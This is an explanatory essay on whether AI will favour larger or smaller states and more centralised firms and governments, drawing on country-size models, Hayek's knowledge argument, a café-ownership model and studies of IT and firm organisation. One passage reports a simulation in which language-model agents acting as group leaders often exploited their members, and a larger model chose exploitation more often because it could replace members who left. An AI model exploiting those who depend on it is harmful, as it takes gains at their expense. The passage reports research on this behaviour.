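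Disagreement could also grow. Spolaore notes that the division between Catholics and Protestants once did much to determine borders in the Low Countries, but later mattered less than the division between Dutch and French speakers. AI-written news and propaganda could create divisions that nobody would now expect to determine borders. Income differences also cause conflict, because voters in a rich region pay more into a common budget than they get back. This gives them a reason to leave even if they agree with the central government on everything else. If the profits from AI go mainly to a few regions, voters there will have a stronger reason to leave.

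Even a large change in these costs may leave borders where they are. *Dynamic dissolutions and unifications* extends the model to two periods and finds that the number of countries inherited from history tends to persist, which may help explain why Africa's colonial borders have lasted. The model predicts fairly well whether a change in costs favours larger or smaller countries, but it predicts poorly how many there will be or when. Overall, it points slightly towards smaller countries if AI mainly improves office work, and towards larger ones if AI mainly matters for defence.

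### Why free trade reduces the benefit of size

The simple line model leaves out one of the main advantages of a large country, its home market. If tariffs keep firms from selling abroad, a firm in a country of five million people has at most five million customers. A firm in a country of three hundred million can specialise far more and spread its costs over many more sales. Under free trade both firms can sell to the whole world, so the size of their own country matters much less. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) conclude in *Economic integration and political disintegration* that even quite small cultural or linguistic groups can then benefit from having their own state.

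Comparisons between countries support this. Spolaore reports that a large population does more for income and growth in countries that trade little, and that openness does much more for small countries than for large ones. These are correlations, and a rich small country may be open because it is rich. Still, the theory predicts both patterns, and it is hard to see how Luxembourg or Singapore could have prospered behind high tariffs.

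Small countries also have a strong interest in keeping trade free, because they depend on foreign markets. The world could therefore settle into large countries that stay closed because they can manage without their neighbours, or small, open countries that need each other to stay open. Etro finds that people can be better off with small, open countries, but a shock that raises trade barriers could still push the world towards large, closed ones. Whether AI favours small states therefore depends partly on whether governments restrict trade in chips and models.

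### When cheaper trade makes countries larger

The argument that trade helps small countries fits the years after 1945, but it does not fit the nineteenth century, when trade grew and the number of states fell. Gancia and colleagues built a model that accounts for both periods. They distinguish the cost of moving goods from the cost of crossing a border. Governments in the model regulate markets and enforce contracts, and they also provide public services such as schools. A single country can do both jobs, or countries can leave market rules to an international union.

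The world in this model consists of many small places. Each is best at making its own products and has its own preferred public services. In some industries, trade works only if a court will enforce the contract, and people expect foreign courts to favour their own citizens. Goods from these industries therefore do not cross a border unless both sides live under the same market rules. Leaving out a constant, the welfare of each place is

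W = γ(1 − β + βU) − δS − φ/S − κ

Here γ is the gain from trade after transport costs, so it rises when transport gets cheaper. β is the share of industries that need a common court. U is the share of the world that lives under the same market rules, and S is the share that belongs to the same country. δ measures how much people lose as their country grows and its services suit them less. φ is the fixed cost of a government. κ is the extra cost of two levels of government, which a place pays only if it belongs to a union.

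Without a union, a country's market rules stop at its border, so U equals S. The best size of a country is then

S = √(φ/(δ − βγ))

As transport gets cheaper, γ rises and so does S, because every border now blocks more valuable trade. A world union removes this reason for size, and the best size falls to

S = √(φ/δ)

This is the same as the efficient size in the line model, with φ in place of k and δ in place of ga/4. In the earlier example, ga = 16 and k = 0.04, so δ = 4 and φ = 0.04. Without gains from trade, the best number of countries is 10. As transport improves and βγ rises to 3, the number falls to 5. Suppose κ is 2.6. Then a union becomes worth its cost just as βγ passes 3, and the number of countries returns to 10, all in a single market. After that, cheaper transport has no effect on the size of countries.

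This part of the theory assumes that all places bargain freely and reach the outcome with the highest average welfare, which poorly describes the age of empire. Gancia and colleagues add a version in which some places have better weapons and can conquer others. The conquerors pay for a war, but they gain a market, take part of what their colonies produce, and make the colonies help pay for a government that provides none of the services the colonies want. Empires appear at an intermediate stage, when trade is valuable enough to fight for but a union is still too expensive. Later the rulers do better by letting the colonies go and signing treaties with them. If the core places also trade more cheaply with one another, they may form a regional union first and admit the rest later.

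Gancia and colleagues test the theory using data on trade, territory and membership of international unions since 1870. They find that growth in trade predicted territorial expansion before international unions existed, and that this relationship reversed afterwards. Membership of a union also predicted a loss of territory. These findings are consistent with the theory, whereas earlier theories linking trade to the size of countries could explain only the period after unions appeared.

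This pattern is much weaker evidence that unions caused countries to shrink. Most of the territory countries lost after 1945 was colonial. Two world wars had ruined the European empires, colonial peoples were demanding independence, and both superpowers opposed the old colonial system. India became independent in August 1947, before the first global trade agreement took effect. Newly independent states then had their own reasons to join trade bodies, so the two trends would probably have appeared together even if neither had caused the other.

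The EU is a harder test because it is the most complete union of the kind in the model, and a small new state inside it would lose little access to markets. Yet no member has lost any of its European territory to secession. Supporters of Scottish independence campaigned on a promise of staying in the EU, so the mechanism seems to affect what people want. But a region that leaves a member state has to apply to join, and any existing member may refuse, including large countries that fear their own separatists. New countries therefore do not automatically get the benefits of a union.

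If AI lowers trade costs again, the effect will depend on which costs fall. Software that designs better shipping routes, or lets an engineer in Nairobi work for a client in Oslo, makes distance matter less. In the model, this raises γ. Trade already under common rules then grows without affecting the size of countries. Where there are no common rules, as in many services, borders become more costly, and governments have a stronger reason to agree on rules or, failing that, to form larger countries. Software that checks a product against the laws of forty countries, or settles a dispute in a way both sides trust, instead lowers β, the share of trade that a border can block. This makes both large countries and unions less necessary.

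AI might also lower κ, for example by translating EU law into 24 languages and checking whether members apply it. A lower κ and cheaper government would together favour small countries inside large unions. That outcome is close to hyper-globalisation, because the members would give up control over market rules. The model does not support the case for a world state, because even its world union provides no public services, and its member countries are smaller than they would be without the union.

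The most doubtful assumption for AI is that people disagree about public services but not about market rules. Gancia and colleagues defend it by arguing that market rules aim mainly at efficiency, which most people want. This is plausible for enforcing contracts, but much less so for rules on privacy, on what a chatbot may tell a child, or on whether an employer may let software dismiss workers. If people disagree strongly about such rules, the union has a heterogeneity cost of its own, and the best union may cover only countries with similar views.

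### The threat of exit

In these models, the disadvantage of size comes from people wanting different things. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) examines a disadvantage that would exist even if everyone wanted the same policies. The leader of a large group has little reason to treat any single member well, because losing one member hardly matters.

They study this in a simple game. An agent on its own pays a fixed cost of 1 in every round. A group splits that cost equally, but each member except the leader loses 0.6 by giving up control. Joining a group of two is therefore not worthwhile, because it saves a member only 0.5, while joining a group of three saves 0.67, which is more than the loss. The leader can also take 0.4 per round from any member, but an exploited member leaves after five rounds. This raises the leader's share of the fixed cost from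 1/3 to 1/2 in a group of three and only from 1/14 to 1/13 in a group of 14, so leaders of large groups have less reason to avoid it. With a 99% chance that the game continues after each round, the fear of losing a member restrains the leader in groups of up to seven. Thirty agents who all want to belong to a group with an honest leader therefore need at least five groups.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of 30 agents, all copies of GPT-6 Luna, a small language model. In five simulations, one agent began in charge of all the others, and in the other five, every agent began alone. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. In 117 of the 200 periods, at least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted. The starting point made only a modest difference, as this happened in 55 of the 100 periods after a centralised start and 62 of the 100 after a decentralised one.

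The agents did not settle into groups of the predicted size, however. They spent only about a quarter of their rounds in groups of three to seven after a centralised start, and 29% after a decentralised one. Some groups grew to 14, lost members and formed again. Having several groups to choose from did not protect members very well. After the first period, leaders exploited their members in 53% of cases following a centralised start and 42% following a decentralised one. Leaders took almost all the gains from cooperation, and after a centralised start the members as a whole ended up slightly worse off than if they had stayed alone.

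The reason is probably that leaders could replace the people they lost. The formula for the limit of seven assumes that a member who leaves never returns, but in the simulations former members often could. A larger model, GPT-6 Sol, seems to have relied on being able to replace members. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues showed it 1,988 decisions that Luna had faced as leader, and Sol chose to exploit someone new in 42% of them, compared with 32% for Luna. When only Sol chose to exploit, its explanations mostly emphasised that new members would soon arrive, while Luna's emphasised the higher costs after a departure. Both models exploited more often in groups of more than seven, as the theory predicts.

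The experiment has serious limits as evidence about AI agents. Its rules forced exploited members to leave, so some of the breakup of large groups was built in. Sol only commented on situations that Luna had created, so the experiment doesn't show what a society of Sol agents would have looked like. It used only five independent random seeds, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rightly present their numbers as descriptive. The limits are more serious for conclusions about countries, because the agents had no territory, armies, languages or families.

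The theory is more useful than the simulations for thinking about states. It implies that the largest honest group shrinks as members have to wait longer to leave, and people who want to leave a country may wait years for a visa. The threat of emigration is therefore a weak restraint on most governments, so most of the restraint has to come from elections and courts. AI could strengthen the threat by letting people keep their jobs when they move, or weaken it by helping governments watch their borders.

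## Can AI give a central authority the knowledge it lacked?

The models of country size assume that a government knows what its citizens want but cannot please all of them at once. Real governments know much less. Economists have long treated the ignorance of central authorities as one of the best reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot, and AI would weaken this reason if it supplied the missing knowledge. This argument about centralisation applies to small countries as much as to large ones.

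### The socialist calculation debate

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that a socialist economy could not allocate resources efficiently. If the state owns every mine and machine, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner then has no good way to tell whether a tonne of steel is worth more in a bridge or in a tractor. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts how the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s and early 1940s that a planning board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself.

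Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, accepted that someone with all the relevant information could work out the best plan by logic alone, but denied that anyone ever has that information. The facts an economy runs on are "never for the whole society 'given' to a single mind", because they exist only as scattered and often contradictory pieces of local knowledge. For example, one person knows of a machine that stands idle on Thursdays, and another makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty. A central office receives mainly statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.

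Hayek thought prices solve this problem. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and buyers use less of it. Few of them need to know why the price rose. Each combines the price with what they know about their own workshop, so no central office has to collect all that knowledge.

Hayek's premise that nobody can give all this knowledge to a single mind combines four claims, which AI may affect differently. People cannot pass on much of what they know in a usable form and in time. Even if they could, no single mind could process it all. Some of this knowledge doesn't exist until people bargain, experiment and choose. Only individuals know how much each of their goals matters to them.

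The claims about passing on and processing knowledge look most vulnerable to better technology. In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities, according to the Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, and Lange later described the market as a computing device of the pre-electronic age. More recently, the legal scholar Feng Xiang has claimed that AI offers the first real alternative to market signals. *AI and Political Economy* (Robson and Tosi) quotes his view as an example of the new optimism. *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) suggests that the debate has reopened because neither Mises nor Hayek gave a conclusive argument that planning is impossible in principle. There is something to this, since Hayek himself called it "just conceptually possible" for a fully informed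 mind to find the solution that prices bring about.

### Who should own the cafés?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model the claims about passing on and processing knowledge in a firm. In a café chain, for example, the headquarters and two managers first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. Finally, they run the business and divide the proceeds.

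The division follows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what they would add by joining the business, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. The managers can work together only through headquarters, so a manager who joins before headquarters adds only what she could do alone. This happens in half of the possible orders. In a sixth, she joins when only headquarters is there, and in the remaining third she joins last.

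Ownership matters because a manager who owns her café can run it without headquarters, while a manager who owns nothing cannot. Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only her own café to work with. The model then needs two more symbols:

- λ is the coordination gain, the number by which v is multiplied when headquarters controls both cafés. If λ is 1.5, the same effort is worth 50% more.
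- α is local autonomy, the fraction of v that the manager could earn from her effort alone in her own café.

The cases in which she joins last are worth the same to her whoever owns the cafés, so they drop out of the comparison. The rest of her reward for extra effort is λv/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and v/6 + αv/2 if the managers own them. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

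λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold everyone tries harder under central ownership and the chain earns more. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6.

The result reverses under Hayek's premise, that a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge and she cannot pass that knowledge on. When headquarters works with only one manager, it gains nothing from owning the other café, so λ disappears from the comparison. Central ownership no longer strengthens anyone's incentive, and it takes away the manager's chance to work alone. The managers should therefore own the cafés, however valuable coordination would have been.

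### What AI changes in the model

AI could make local knowledge transferable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that software can read old paper records, learn a skilled worker's habits from transcripts of her work, and find patterns in data that no person would notice. For example, a retailer's head office can now use sales records to find which customers are loyal to peppermint ice cream, something a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the café, the coordination gain returns and the threshold is again 1 + 3α.

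AI could also let headquarters handle more cafés at once. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés. Adding up the incentives of all the managers, and assuming that the cafés are alike, gives the condition

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two cafés that headquarters can handle fully, this is again 1 + 3α. The table applies it to a chain of ten.

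| Cafés headquarters can handle (K), out of 10 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.2 | λ must exceed, if α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.98 |

If α is 0.2 and headquarters can handle only two of the ten cafés, coordination has to make effort more than six times as productive before the condition guarantees that central ownership is better. If headquarters can handle all ten, coordination only has to make effort about 25% more productive.

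The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so these numbers are not necessarily the points at which a chain should switch. A chain with λ = 2, α = 0.2 and K = 5 falls short of 2.5, but central ownership might still be better for it if, for example, investment by headquarters is far more valuable than investment by the managers. The formula also understates what headquarters can contribute, because in the smaller groups that determine bargaining power it assigns no value to a café that headquarters cannot attend to. A real head office would at least leave that café standing instructions. The model supports the claim that more processing capacity makes central ownership more attractive, but nobody knows by how much, since Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any real firm. The evidence they cite on growing firms mostly predates current AI.

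A larger gap between the model and Hayek's argument is that nobody in the model makes a bad decision out of ignorance. Hayek's concern was that a distant office would make worse decisions because it did not know enough. In the model, all the parties cooperate in the end, and ownership affects the chain's output only by changing how hard people try. The model is therefore good at explaining why a firm might buy up its franchisees when knowledge can move, but it explains little about how well the firm would then run them.

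It also doesn't establish how many decisions headquarters would make. In this theory, the owner has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, but can delegate that right. A chain could buy all ten cafés and still let each manager write her own menu, which would make the firm larger but not much more centralised.

### Rare cases, delay and law

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig raise several objections to their own conclusion. One is that AI systems learn most from common situations, while an experienced radiologist may recognise a disease that hardly ever appears in the data. In slides with the same title, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) accept this but reply that it "fights the premise of the workshop" at which they spoke, which was about AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. That reply is fair for a conditional forecast, but it does not help a ministry decide what to centralise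 now, when AI systems still fail at a large share of real work.

Delay is a weaker objection to centralisation, because few decisions in a school system or a tax office depend on milliseconds. It matters more for a Mars rover, which has to steer itself because radio signals take minutes to arrive, and for a trading program, which may need to run next to the exchange. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson are probably right that an economy could be far more centralised than today's even though signals can't travel faster than light.

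Contracts between AI agents would still be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance everything that might happen. An agent in a warehouse may therefore need the right to act when something unforeseen happens. Whether this counts as decentralisation depends on who chose the agent's goals. If one company chooses the goals for agents in ten thousand warehouses, control is still central even though the agents make decisions locally.

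Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer that a single strong AI agent often does better than a team of agents. The studies they cite test how well AI systems complete assigned tasks, such as searching for information. This is weak evidence about an economy, where millions of people hold the relevant facts and may not want to share them.

Law can also keep decision-making decentralised. Competition authorities can block mergers, privacy rules can stop a company from pooling data, and a country may require human judges to pass sentence even if software would be more consistent. Hitzig and Brynjolfsson describe this as a matter of politics and law more than of economics, but politics is a large part of any forecast about states. Law does not always favour decentralisation, because the same legislature that limits a firm may also give a ministry new powers.

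They concede that local decisions may have an advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, when reacting quickly to local information is useful. Hayek went further, arguing that economic problems arise only because things change. Rapid AI development would presumably bring many such changes, so AI could make central control easier in the long run while making local judgement more valuable during the transition.

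### The cost of computing a plan

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, examines what it would take to plan a whole economy if the planners had perfect data. It starts from linear programming, a method for finding the best mix of outputs when resources are limited. The work grows roughly as n to the power 3.5, where n is the number of quantities to choose, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

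The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could find the best plan for that many products in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With a thousand places, the plan has 12 billion quantities and takes about a thousand years to compute. Setting only the prices and leaving the rest to firms would not help, because computing the best prices is as hard as computing the best plan.

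These figures are out of date. Finishing the plan within a year would take a computer a thousand times faster, and finishing it within a day would take one about 370,000 times faster. Neither speedup is absurd, since the mathematician Martin Grötschel estimated that better machines and methods made one production-planning problem 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. However, if place, time and quality multiplied the number of goods by a million instead of a thousand, the work would grow by a factor of 10²¹. Fixed costs make planning harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much half empty as full, and no general method can efficiently solve large problems with such costs.

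A stronger objection to Shalizi's argument is that a planner may not need the best plan. Markets don't find it either, and Hayek admitted that their adjustments are probably never perfect. In Shalizi's calculation, accepting a slightly worse plan saves little computing time, but only because he still requires a guarantee that the plan is close to the best one. Large firms routinely plan with rough methods that offer no such guarantee. A central authority with good rough methods could still waste less than a badly functioning market.

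Shalizi also considers the shortcut of dividing the economy into parts and ignoring most of the connections between them. Each part would resemble a firm, and faster computers would allow larger parts. This fits well with the role of K in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model. Both arguments suggest that more computing power lets one office plan more of the economy, but neither gives much reason to expect that one office could plan all of it.

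### Knowledge that has to be created

If some knowledge does not exist until people act, faster computers cannot collect it for a central authority beforehand. In Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2023 that Hayek cared about the creation of information as much as its use. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* similarly describes market outcomes as a consequence of people's choices and actions. Someone looking for a flat may not know how much she would pay for a balcony until another buyer bids against her. A model trained on her messages might predict the amount, but the messages would not contain a decision she had not yet made.

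Thinking Machines, an AI company, has also made this case. In a July 2026 statement quoted in DBx (2026), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, the company cites Hayek and says that a centralised intelligence would face the same problem as a central planner. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells tools that let customers adapt models to their own needs, but it may still be right.

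An AI planner could respond by running experiments, such as offering flats at different prices and seeing who takes them. But if the offers are real and people spend their own money, the planner has recreated a market. The objection is therefore a strong argument against abolishing prices but a much weaker one against concentrating control, because a very large retailer learns from its customers' choices just as a corner shop does.

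The same problem arises in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café. The neighbourhood changes, so a record of everything the manager knows will soon be out of date, and headquarters needs her to keep learning. But she may see little point if software will copy what she learns and headquarters may later do without her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentive to invest in their own skills.

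Shalizi notes that people will also misreport their resources and capacities to planners, and that mathematics has no good remedy. A factory director who admits that he could produce more can expect a higher target next year. AI could expose false claims about what the factory had produced by comparing his report with electricity use and deliveries, but it is much harder to show what the factory could have produced if everyone had tried. Nobody lies in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, since the parties agree on who will own the knowledge and it is then transferred intact. Markets reduce the problem by making people pay for what they claim to need, although this also lets the rich make their needs count for more.

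Another objection is that an economy may be too complex to predict. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* (2025) summarises the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that AI cannot gather enough data to predict systems whose parts influence one another. This is persuasive against a fixed five-year plan, but less so against an authority that watches events and changes its instructions every hour. Such an authority can correct many of its mistakes without having foreseen them, just as users of tin adjust to mine closures they did not predict.

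But AI may also make the economy harder to follow. If companies use it to launch products and change prices faster, a central office has more to process. Suppose AI doubles K from 5 to 10 while the number of assets to coordinate also doubles, from 10 to 20. With α at 0.2, the threshold for λ barely moves, from about 2.5 to 2.4. AI's gains in processing capacity favour the centre only if they outpace the growth in information to process, and it is far from obvious that they will.

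### When the managers have AI too

The argument so far treats AI mainly as a tool for headquarters. *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb's comment on the chapter, points out that knowledge can also move outwards. In many franchises, headquarters has the unwritten knowledge, about marketing or supply chains, while the local routine is already in a manual. A restaurant owner with capable AI could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge.

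In the model, this raises α, the share of the value that a manager can achieve alone. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold for λ rises from 1.24 to 1.98 when headquarters can handle all ten cafés. A chain with λ = 1.5 would then fall below the threshold, although central ownership might still be better for other reasons. AI could also reduce λ itself. Online marketplaces already coordinate payments and deliveries for many independent sellers, so some of the gain from working together no longer requires a common owner.

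Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from headquarters, but argue that centralisation will remain more attractive where decisions depend heavily on one another. This is reasonable for an airline, whose flights share crews and aircraft, but much less convincing for hairdressers. The net effect of AI probably differs a great deal between industries, which a single prediction for the whole economy hides.

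Much also depends on who supplies the AI. Goldfarb expects it to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did, and says that competition between models would limit their developers' power. Acemoglu, however, fears that a large share of humanity could get its information from the same model. If ten thousand independent restaurants all followed one AI supplier's advice, their decisions would be less decentralised than their ownership.

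### From firms to states

Even if AI clearly favoured larger, more centralised firms, it might not favour more centralised states. The main difference, as Shalizi explains, is that a firm can compare two plans by how much money each would make, but a whole economy cannot. Money is a claim on goods that someone else produces, and an economy cannot sensibly maximise its claims on itself. Planners must instead decide how many towels to give up for more nappies, and citizens disagree about such trade-offs.

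Voting would settle only part of this. Nobody could vote on 12 million products, so citizens would have to choose between summaries, and officials would fill in the rest. Shalizi argues that these details involve values as much as the summaries do. A dictator could avoid the vote, but he too would have no considered opinion on most of the products. He would have to leave the details to officials, who would settle them by bargaining and favouritism.

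Better information doesn't remove this disagreement. A ministry that knew exactly what every parent wanted from the local school would still have to choose if half of them wanted religious education and half did not. In terms of the country-size models, the government could use AI to measure the heterogeneity cost, but this would not reduce it. Even if the ministry set a different policy for each town, the towns would depend on its willingness to respect their wishes, which they would not if they ran their own schools.

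Firms also rely on market prices when they plan. A café chain buys flour and rents premises at market prices, so it can tell when a plan is wasteful. If the state planned everything, it would lose these prices, and Mises's problem would return. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, the parties also choose the owner together and can divide the gains. But a national government can take over a city's powers without the city's consent and without offering it anything in return.

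The argument about firms applies best to public tasks with an agreed aim. Nearly everyone wants the electricity grid to stay on, and power stations have to match demand at every moment. Here λ is high and disagreement is low, so AI could well move more decisions to a national control room. The argument applies less well to deciding where to build the power stations, because the people who would live next to them have their own interests.

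All of this assumes that the central authority is trying to serve its citizens. If it is not, Hayek's problem protects them much less, because taking a farm's harvest requires less knowledge than running the farm well. A government that only wants the grain needs to know where it is, but does not need to understand the soil, the weather or the people who work there. Acemoglu gives the example of the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information to take as much grain as possible, and he used it for that. In Acemoglu's view, the famine was not caused by a failure to compute the right allocation. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) had already warned in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralised information makes it easier to centralise authority, and with it corruption.

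## What computing and AI have done to firms and cities

The café model explains why AI might favour central ownership, but it contains no data on real firms. Such data exist for older technology, because companies have used computers for more than half a century and statisticians have recorded their sales, staff and locations for most of that time. Firms and cities are therefore the best-measured cases of technology changing the scale of organisation, although most of the evidence predates generative AI, which writes text and code.

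### Larger chains, less choice for shop managers

In American retail, the sales share of the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today, according to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig. The online magazine ProMarket, which gives 30% for the 1990s and over 40% for the 2010s, describes the figure as an average across industries. It is therefore closer to the four biggest pharmacy chains' share of pharmacy sales than to four companies' share of all retail sales. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982, but only about a quarter in 2017.

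Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, citing research by Smith and Ocampo, report that most of the rise in national concentration since 1990 came from chains entering new places. A town may therefore have as many competing shops as before, even if the same few companies own the shops in every town.

Computers also moved decisions to headquarters. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system that forecast customer traffic and told each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and by 1991 a system generated each store's orders automatically. Central managers decided what each store would stock. Walmart became both larger and more centralised, whereas the Mrs. Fields system is evidence only of centralisation.

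Corporate concentration was rising long before companies had computers, so computers can't be the whole explanation. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2022) found that the largest 1% of American corporations had increased their share of assets and sales persistently for a century. The rise was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. It was also closely related to an industry's investment in research and information technology. *Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2017) attributes much of the growth in concentration since 1980 to software that firms keep to themselves. Computers probably continued an older process, in which large fixed investments favour large firms.

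### More sales without many more workers

The best evidence on individual firms comes from *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and Wang, 2023), which used census data on about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013 and compared each firm with itself over time. When a firm spent 10% more on IT per worker, its sales were about 1% higher, and it had about 0.6% more employees the following year. Over periods of three years or more, the link with employment disappeared and the link with sales weakened.

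Firms may also buy more computers because they are growing. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the share of desk workers in each industry to predict its IT spending. They estimated that 10% more IT spending per worker raised sales by about 6% and had no significant effect on employment. They concluded that the effect on sales is probably causal.

The 6% figure is unreliable because it is several times the usual estimate, though the direction of the effect is more believable. Errors in the spending data might explain part of the gap. Industries with many desk workers, such as finance, differ from others in many ways that could also raise sales, and the method works only if those differences don't matter.

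A likely mechanism is that software makes a good routine cheap to copy. In 2002 the pharmacy chain CVS found that its way of filling prescriptions was driving customers away. It built a better process into its software and introduced it in 4,000 pharmacies. Designing such a process costs much the same for one shop as for 4,000, so the largest chains gain most. Consistent with this, firms that spent more on IT opened more branches and entered more places and industries, and the effect of IT on sales was greater for larger firms. In a revised version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) build a model around such copying and call the effects on employment "smaller and more ambiguous". IT seems to have increased firms' output much more than their headcount.

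IT's effect on firm size has changed direction before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that research on the years 1976 to 1989 linked IT to smaller firms. A common explanation is that computers made it easier to buy from outside suppliers, so companies did less themselves. Later systems, which connected a company's own branches, seem to have had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Extrapolating the trend in 1990 would have led people to expect firms to keep shrinking, which is a good reason not to assume that AI will continue the trend of the 2000s.

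### Tools that move decisions up or down

A larger firm isn't necessarily more centralised. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) argues that computing combines information technology, which decentralises decisions, with communication technology, which centralises them. A nurse with better information can treat more patients without asking a doctor. Ambassadors once made decisions about war and peace because they could not consult their governments in time, but now they mostly pass on instructions.

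Their model assumes that workers learn to handle the most common problems and pass the rest to a manager. It needs four symbols:

- a is the cost of teaching a worker to handle every kind of problem.
- h is the time a manager spends on each question.
- M is the cost of employing and training a manager.
- p is the frequency of the rarest kind of problem that a worker learns to handle.

It pays to teach workers another kind of problem as long as this costs less than the manager's time it saves. The best stopping point is therefore

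p = a/(hM)

Cheaper information lowers a, so workers learn to handle rarer problems and decide more for themselves. Cheaper communication lowers h, so workers learn less and ask for help more often. The table illustrates this with M fixed at 2, assuming that problem frequency falls steadily from the most common kind to the rarest.

| Case | a | h | Problems passed to the manager | Workers per manager |
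|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.4 | 6% | 40 |
| Cheaper information | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2% | 160 |
| Cheaper communication | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% | 20 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6% | 80 |

If both costs halve, workers make the same decisions, but each manager can supervise twice as many of them. A firm can therefore lose half its managers without becoming more or less centralised. The fall to 20 workers per manager in the third row depends on the numbers chosen, because lower communication costs lead workers to ask more questions but also let managers spend less time on each.

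To test the theory, Bloom and colleagues combined a 2006 survey of plant managers with data on the technology their firms used. The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked how much a plant manager could invest without permission from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products and marketing. They also asked whether workers or managers set the pace of work and allocated tasks. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the firms performed.

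The main information technology was enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that combines a company's records of orders, stocks, machines and money. Plant managers in firms with ERP had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy than those in similar firms without it, while plant managers in firms with internal communication networks had about 0.19 less. These differences would roughly cancel out in a firm that installed both. This may be why the number of computers per worker, which mixes the two effects, had no clear relationship with autonomy. On the factory floor, software for design and machine control was associated with more autonomy for workers and more people reporting to each plant manager. Networks seemed to reduce workers' autonomy, but this result was not statistically significant.

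These differences are modest, and many firms with ERP must have given their managers less freedom than firms without it. The opposite signs are still good evidence for the theory, because ERP and networks should have affected autonomy in the same way if computers mattered mainly by making coordination easier. There is some further support from continental Europe, where firms farther from Walldorf, the German town where the ERP company SAP began, were less likely to use ERP and gave their plant managers less autonomy. The second relationship was only weakly significant.

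Brynjolfsson and colleagues list enterprise resource planning (ERP) software among the systems that make large firms easier to run, while Bloom and colleagues find that it moves decisions away from headquarters. Both can be right, since the same software may help a company grow and lead it to delegate more.

### Which kind of tool is AI?

Current AI can serve as either technology. For a customer-support worker, it is mainly an information tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that an assistant that suggested replies to such workers raised their productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, largely by spreading the methods of the best workers. Novices who can find answers on screen have less need to ask a supervisor.

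AI can help headquarters communicate with branches. A model that summarises reports from 500 branches and drafts a reply to each lets the centre answer questions with much less effort. AI can also help with monitoring, which often favours central control. Bloom and colleagues cite research on haulage, where on-board computers in lorries made it easier to check how carefully drivers drove. Firms then relied less on independent drivers and more on employees.

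The support assistant also shows a problem with treating AI as an ordinary information tool. A worker may settle more cases without asking anyone while choosing fewer of the answers herself, because the software suggests them and the company decides how the software works. She would seem more independent if researchers counted the questions she passes up to managers, but less independent if they asked who sets the rules. Mrs. Fields gave its shop managers orders when it could have offered its forecasts as advice, and an employer can make the same choice with AI.

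When an AI agent does the whole job, there may be no worker whose autonomy could change, and whoever sets the agent's goals has control. As companies move from assistants to agents, AI will probably empower junior staff less than the early support study suggests.

### Where knowledge is stable and where it changes fast

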